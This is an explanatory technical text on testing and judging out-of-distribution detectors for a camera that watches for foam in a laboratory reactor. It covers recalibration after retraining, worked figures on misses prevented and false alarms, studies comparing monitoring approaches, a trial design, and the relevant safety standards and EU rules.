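Even then, a generated picture of "brown foam on a black suspension" can't show how such foam actually looks through this glass, how fast it rises or how often the monitor misses it. Generated images may add variety to the training data, but the monitor has to be tested on real runs.

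### Retest the old conditions and recalibrate the detector

After retraining, the laboratory replays its saved test runs through the new monitor and counts the misses separately for each condition. Suppose the old monitor missed foam in none of 60 pale runs and 25 of 60 dark ones, while the new one misses it in four pale runs and two dark ones. Total misses have fallen from 25 to six, but the monitor has become worse on pale mixtures, which are the most common. If the laboratory has also locked the camera's exposure, the old recordings no longer match the images the camera now produces, and the laboratory needs new runs of the pale mixtures as well as the dark ones.

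After the monitor is retrained, any OOD detector that uses its features has to be rebuilt. For example, an image might have the features (3, 1) before retraining and (1, 3) afterwards. If the weights in the last layer are swapped too, the monitor's answer stays the same, but the image is now 2.8 units from its stored features, so the detector may treat a familiar scene as new. The software has to recompute the features of all the reference images, including the permanent original set, and restart any drift chart that uses OOD scores.

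With a separate encoder, the features stay the same, but the reference data still lacks images of the dark suspension. Until the laboratory adds the new training images to that data, the detector will keep flagging a condition that the monitor can now handle.

Both designs need a new threshold, set using whole runs that were not used in training. Nineteen runs are enough to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run, but if only one run in 100 involves a dark suspension, there is an 83% chance that none of the 19 does. The overall limit could then hold even if every dark run raised a false alarm, so dark suspensions need their own calibration runs.

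Adding dark mixtures to the reference can also make a crust of dark solids count as in-distribution. The laboratory should repeat the staged tests with a crust, a covered lens and an unlisted flask before it adds dark suspensions to the operating conditions. Until then, the recipe check should keep warning chemists that the monitor doesn't cover dark suspensions.

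## Judge whether the OOD detector makes the installation safer

An OOD detector makes a reactor safer only if it raises an alarm when the monitor misses foam, and does so early enough for someone to act. A high AUROC doesn't establish this, because it counts every unfamiliar image equally, whether or not the monitor misreads it. Whoever approves the installation needs to know how many dangerous misses the detector prevents and how many normal runs it interrupts.

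### How many misses the detector prevents

Suppose 5% of foaming runs take place in unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor misses the foam in 2% of familiar runs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. In 1,000 foaming runs, it would miss the foam in 19 of the 950 familiar runs and 20 of the 50 unfamiliar ones, or 3.9% of all runs.

The laboratory then adds a detector that flags 40 of the 50 unfamiliar runs, and every flag leads to a response in time. The benefit depends on which 40 runs it flags:

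| Unfamiliar runs that the detector flags | Misses prevented | Misses left in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of them, regardless of the monitor's errors | 16 | 23 (2.3%) |
| All 20 that the monitor missed, plus 20 others | 20 | 19 (1.9%) |
| All 30 that the monitor got right, plus 10 others | 10 | 29 (2.9%) |

In each case the detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar runs, so a benchmark that counts only how many it catches would rate all three the same. A detector that flagged 30 runs instead of 40 might prevent no errors, because the monitor could have got all 30 right. This could happen if the detector responds strongly to a new lamp, under which the monitor still finds the foam, and weakly to fogged glass, which hides the foam.

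Even a perfect OOD detector would not prevent the 19 misses in familiar runs. A detector's value also depends on how often conditions change. The detector in the first row would prevent about three of 24 misses if 1% of foaming runs were unfamiliar, and 64 of 96 if 20% were. A laboratory that tries new reactions every week therefore has far more to gain than one that repeats the same recipe.

### How much operation it interrupts

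Suppose that one run in 100 foams, that 5% of the calm runs are also unfamiliar, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar runs. For the 1,000 foaming runs there are then 99,000 calm ones, and the detector interrupts about 8,660 of the calm runs, or roughly 540 for each miss it prevents. If each interruption means a two-minute look at a live picture, preventing one miss takes 18 hours of attention, which may be reasonable for a vessel that could injure someone. Few laboratories would accept that many interruptions if each one meant throwing away the batch.

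Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that keep both sides in view. Let S be a score for how safe the outcome is and M a score for how much useful work gets done. Averaged over the test cases:

safety gain = S(with detector) − S(without detector)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect monitor) − S(with detector)

availability cost = M(without detector) − M(with detector)

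The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the monitor on its own. If S is 0 for a missed foam and 1 otherwise, the detector in the first row of the table has a safety gain of 1.6% and a residual hazard of 2.3% over the foaming runs, which add up to the original 3.9%.

S doesn't have to be 0 or 1. A laboratory can count foam near the vent as worse than a thin layer far below it, and can also count the harm a false alarm does. If an OOD alarm stops the stirrer during a heat-releasing reaction, the outcome may be worse than with no detector, making the safety gain negative. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures to compare driving monitors. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues warn that such results hold only for the model and conditions tested, so a good score on road scenes can't be carried over to a reactor.

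### Does OOD detection target the wrong thing?

Some of the same researchers argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) that detectors should look for inputs the model gets wrong, which they call "out of model scope", rather than unfamiliar inputs. One of their objections is that nobody can say where "out of distribution" begins. When they brightened a set of small photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. After the first step, the photographs were visibly different from the training images, but the model still classified four in five correctly.

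The main experiment simulates a perfect OOD detector, which is easy because the researchers know which test images are unfamiliar. They tested it with two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When those images showed new classes, the perfect detector still let through more than 7% of the model's errors in most experiments, because those errors occurred on familiar images. With altered lighting, blur and deliberate attacks, it let through more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

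The share of errors an OOD detector catches depends heavily on the mix of images. In the reactor example, a perfect detector catches 20 of the 39 misses, about half. If half the foaming runs were unfamiliar, it would catch 200 of 210, or 95%. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it would be on a reactor where unfamiliar runs are rare.

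Guérin and colleagues would object even to a score that measured unfamiliarity perfectly. Their objection differs from that of Li, Lu and colleagues, who doubt that the usual scores measure unfamiliarity.

#### Predicting the danger directly

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, make a similar argument using a control system. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the motion became very unlike the training data but the pole stayed up, so an OOD alarm would have been pointless.

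They propose to predict the safety margin instead, meaning the smallest distance to a limit over the next few moments. For the reactor, with the vent at height H and a required gap of 3 cm, it would be

ρ = min over the next 16 seconds of (H − foam height − 3 cm)

The software raises an alarm when the predicted ρ falls below an allowance for prediction error. It sets the allowance to cover a share 1 − δ of the past errors, and adjusts δ after every step:

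new δ = δ + γ(0.1 − e)

Here e is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.005, as in the experiments, one failure lowers δ by 0.0045 and one success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one failure, so over a long period the allowance fails about 10% of the time, however much the conditions change. But with these settings, the formula guarantees a failure rate within one percentage point of 10% only after about 18,000 steps, and the failures may cluster at the worst moments.

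In one test, a simulated model car lost five of its 21 distance readings. A plain predictor caught 48% of the safety violations, and the adaptive allowance raised this to 56%. The group then retrained the predictor on the new-condition runs where it had made large errors, which raised the figure to 94%. Precision fell from 100% for the plain predictor to 76% for the final version. Most of the improvement came from examples of the new condition, which a laboratory doesn't have when that condition first appears.

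The method also assumes that the software has error-free measurements of the system's state. A thermometer can come close to this for temperature, so a laboratory could try the method for overheating. But the monitor measures foam height with the camera. If the monitor fails to detect the foam, the predicted margin stays large while the foam rises.

#### The reply: error predictors need errors

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) defend a form of OOD detection for robots that fold towels or put parts on pegs. They point out that a failure classifier needs examples of failure, that robots fail in too many ways to collect them all, and that a classifier may not recognise a kind of failure it wasn't trained on. One earlier project recorded about 2,000 robot attempts in roughly two hours to collect failures for such a classifier. A laboratory with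 five reactor runs a week would need almost eight years to record as many runs.

Xu and colleagues therefore train only on successful attempts and flag departures from them. Their method detected failures more accurately and faster than the existing methods they compared it with. But robot failures are easier to detect this way than a foam monitor's misses, because a dropped towel looks different from anything in a successful attempt, while missed foam may look much like foam the monitor has found many times. Even for the robots, an unfamiliar scene didn't always lead to failure. With a crumpled towel and a stray spatula on the table, neither of which was in the training data, the robot usually failed but could still succeed.

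KGFP and DOBI, the two error predictors for people detectors, both worked well in conditions like those in their training and poorly in some new ones. Error predictors therefore seem to be the better tool in familiar conditions, where a laboratory can collect examples of people the detector missed, but OOD detectors are still needed for conditions that nobody has recorded.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a way to find unsupported answers without looking for unusual inputs or outputs. It checks whether the features that an answer is known to depend on are present inside the model, and discards the answer if they are absent. This suits a landing camera, which should have a runway in view. It suits a foam monitor less well, because foam features are also absent when the vessel is calm. The check could still confirm that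 the model has found the vessel and the liquid surface.

The disagreement is more about how to test detectors than how to build them. Guérin and colleagues would keep most existing OOD methods but leave images that the model misreads out of the detector's reference set. In their tests of one simple detector, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. The logic also holds for a foam monitor, since a dark suspension that the monitor misread in training shouldn't count as safe.

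### The landing study

The 2026 experiment by Dario and colleagues applies the three measures to runway detection. The full experiment runs a conditions check first, then the image check and finally the logit check, both described earlier. The conditions check uses the aircraft's position and angle, obtained from data other than the image, to reject pictures taken outside an approved approach path.

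The data came from a public set of simulated landings. The group removed 36% of its 12,212 training images because they fell outside the written operating conditions. It then trained the model on images of 22 runways, validated it on five more and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway, drew a false box or placed the box too inaccurately (an IoU below 0.7).

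The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures. The other columns are shares of all test images.

| Checks in use | Errors caught (safety gain) | Errors let through (residual hazard) | Correct answers rejected (availability cost) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
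| Logits | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Conditions and logits | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image and logits | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

As Dario and colleagues emphasise, the checks complement each other and together catch about half of the errors, but the last column is less encouraging. The three checks together reject 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors in 8.2% of all images, and the checks caught them in 9.7%. Most of the fall in residual hazard therefore comes from accepting fewer answers. The accepted answers are only slightly more reliable than before, and adding the image check to the other two doesn't improve them.

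The image check rejected every picture with strong brightness changes or noise. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such degradation is rare. It would not be acceptable on a reactor whose glass fogs up in every run. They themselves conclude that the system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

For a fixed camera, the order of the checks is worth copying. The recipe and the reactor log come first, since they can rule out a run before any image is checked. Simple image checks come next, and scores from the network come last. The comparison of the training images with the written conditions, the split by runway (by vessel or run, on a reactor) and the comparison with random rejection are also worth copying.

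The study's percentages don't transfer to a foam monitor. Every test image contained exactly one runway, while most images of a reactor show no foam. Runway backgrounds, like those in road scenes, also vary far more than a reactor's. The study treated each image separately, whereas a foam monitor has hundreds of chances in one run to detect the foam or repeat the same mistake.

### Direct evidence from laboratories

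Four searches of arXiv and PubMed found no test of an OOD detector on a laboratory vessel monitor. The search was small, and such a test may exist elsewhere, for example in a company's files.

The laboratory studies by Li, Yang and colleagues; Munguia-Galeano and colleagues; and Lin, Wang and colleagues concern the monitor's own outputs. *UDE DIATOMS in the Wild 2024*, a set of microscope images of freshwater algae, does include an OOD experiment, and describes how a classifier should reject species absent from its training set instead of naming the next best one. Although this is laboratory imaging, misidentifying a species doesn't cause injuries.

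A trial to fill the gap could start from existing equipment:

1. Fix the monitor, the detector, the threshold and the response in advance.
2. Run the detector silently for three months and record every run. This shows how often unfamiliar conditions occur and how many calm runs the detector would interrupt.
3. Stage foam in familiar conditions and in several that the training images lack, such as a new flask, a hood lamp, a dark suspension and fogged glass.
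4. Replay the recordings through the monitor alone and through the monitor with the detector. Count the foaming runs in which no alarm of either kind came in time, and weight each condition by its frequency in step 2.
5. Repeat some staged runs live, with operators who don't know when the foam will come, and measure the time until the pump stops.

Step 4 needs two further comparisons. One replaces the detector with OOD alarms raised at random times, as often as the detector raised them. The other removes the detector and lowers the monitor's own threshold for hazard alarms until it raises as many extra alarms as the detector did. If the lower threshold prevents as many misses, the laboratory doesn't need the detector.

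How precisely the trial can measure the detector's catch rate depends on the number of foams the monitor misses rather than the total number of runs. If the monitor misses foam in 20 of 50 unfamiliar runs and the detector catches 16 of those 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 95%. With 300 unfamiliar runs and 120 misses, the margin shrinks to about seven percentage points either way. It would be better to spread those 300 runs over six conditions, with 50 runs each, than to do them all under one.

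The live runs in step 5 matter because replaying recorded data can make a system look safer than it is. Ferreira and colleagues cite a driving study in which simulating the whole vehicle exposed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. They also describe a case from aircraft taxiing, where a safety monitoring system prevented every runway exit that the neural network would have caused in the experimental dataset. So a monitoring system can measurably improve safety, at least in simulation.

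### Advisory camera or safety component

The claims an approver may make for the camera depend on whether anyone's safety relies on it. An advisory camera gives an extra warning on a reactor that is acceptably safe without it, for example because a relief device, a temperature cut-out and a limited feed already control the risk. The approver can check whether a camera is advisory by removing it from the risk assessment. If the remaining risk is too high, the camera is performing a safety function, even if it is labelled advisory. An OOD alarm that holds the feed automatically is also performing a safety function if the assessment relies on that hold.

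IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, rates the whole chain from the sensor to the valve. For a function that a plant needs no more than once a year, the lowest safety integrity level (SIL 1) requires dangerous failures on fewer than one demand in ten. Each higher level is ten times stricter. If the plant needs the function more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

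The 2.3% in the worked example would fit within SIL 1, but meeting the numerical limit isn't enough for the rating. IEC 61508 also sets requirements for specification, development and testing, because some faults recur whenever the same conditions do. Missing foam on every dark suspension is one such fault. If a laboratory switched entirely to unfamiliar mixtures, the same monitor and detector would miss 8% of foaming runs.

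ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals specifically with AI in safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance but no requirements that an installer could certify against. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Its definition of a safety component includes software, and it requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Whether this covers a network whose weights stay fixed after training is debatable, so an installer should raise the question with the assessment body early. The regulation excludes machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. This exclusion may cover a home-made reactor rig, but not a production line.

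The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classified an AI system as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that needed outside assessment under certain EU laws, including machinery law. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. An approver should check the current consolidated texts for the dates and for what the AI Act and machinery law each cover, since older summaries will be wrong on the dates and may be wrong on machinery.

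An advisory camera avoids most of these product rules, but the employer still has to keep the workplace safe. The camera can also become a safety component without anyone deciding that it should. If chemists stop checking the vessel because the camera has been reliable for a year, the risk assessment no longer matches how they work.

### A checklist for the approver

Ferreira and colleagues describe a certification scheme for self-driving vehicles in which one party applies, another assesses the evidence and a third sets the requirements and approves. A small laboratory can at least make sure that the approver isn't the person who built the monitor. They also note that certifying a vision model requires knowing how its errors affect the safety of the whole system, and that this problem is unsolved. The approver therefore has to judge the installation from several kinds of evidence:

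| Question | Evidence to ask for | Not enough on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Does safety rely on the camera? | The risk assessment with the camera deleted | A label that says "advisory" |
| Where is the monitor meant to work? | The written conditions, with the number of training runs for each | The total number of images |
| How often does it miss a hazard? | Misses and upper bounds for each important condition, from whole runs kept out of training | Average accuracy on random frames |
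| Does the detector catch those misses? | The share of missed hazards that it flags at the threshold in service | AUROC or FPR95 |
| Would something simpler work? | Comparisons with random alarms and with a lower hazard threshold | A comparison with other OOD detectors |
| What does it interrupt? | OOD alarms per 100 calm runs, and the time or material that each one costs | A false-alarm rate per image |
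| Does the response come in time? | Live staged runs, timed from the first foam to the safe state | The computing time of the model |
| Is the response itself safe? | A safe state and a time limit for each process stage, approved by someone who knows the reaction | An emergency stop that switches everything off |
| What happens if the camera fails? | Tests with the camera unplugged, covered and without mains power | A statement that backup sensors exist |
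| Will the evidence stay valid? | Recorded versions of both models, drift checks with a named owner, and a list of changes that require new tests | A test report from the day of installation |
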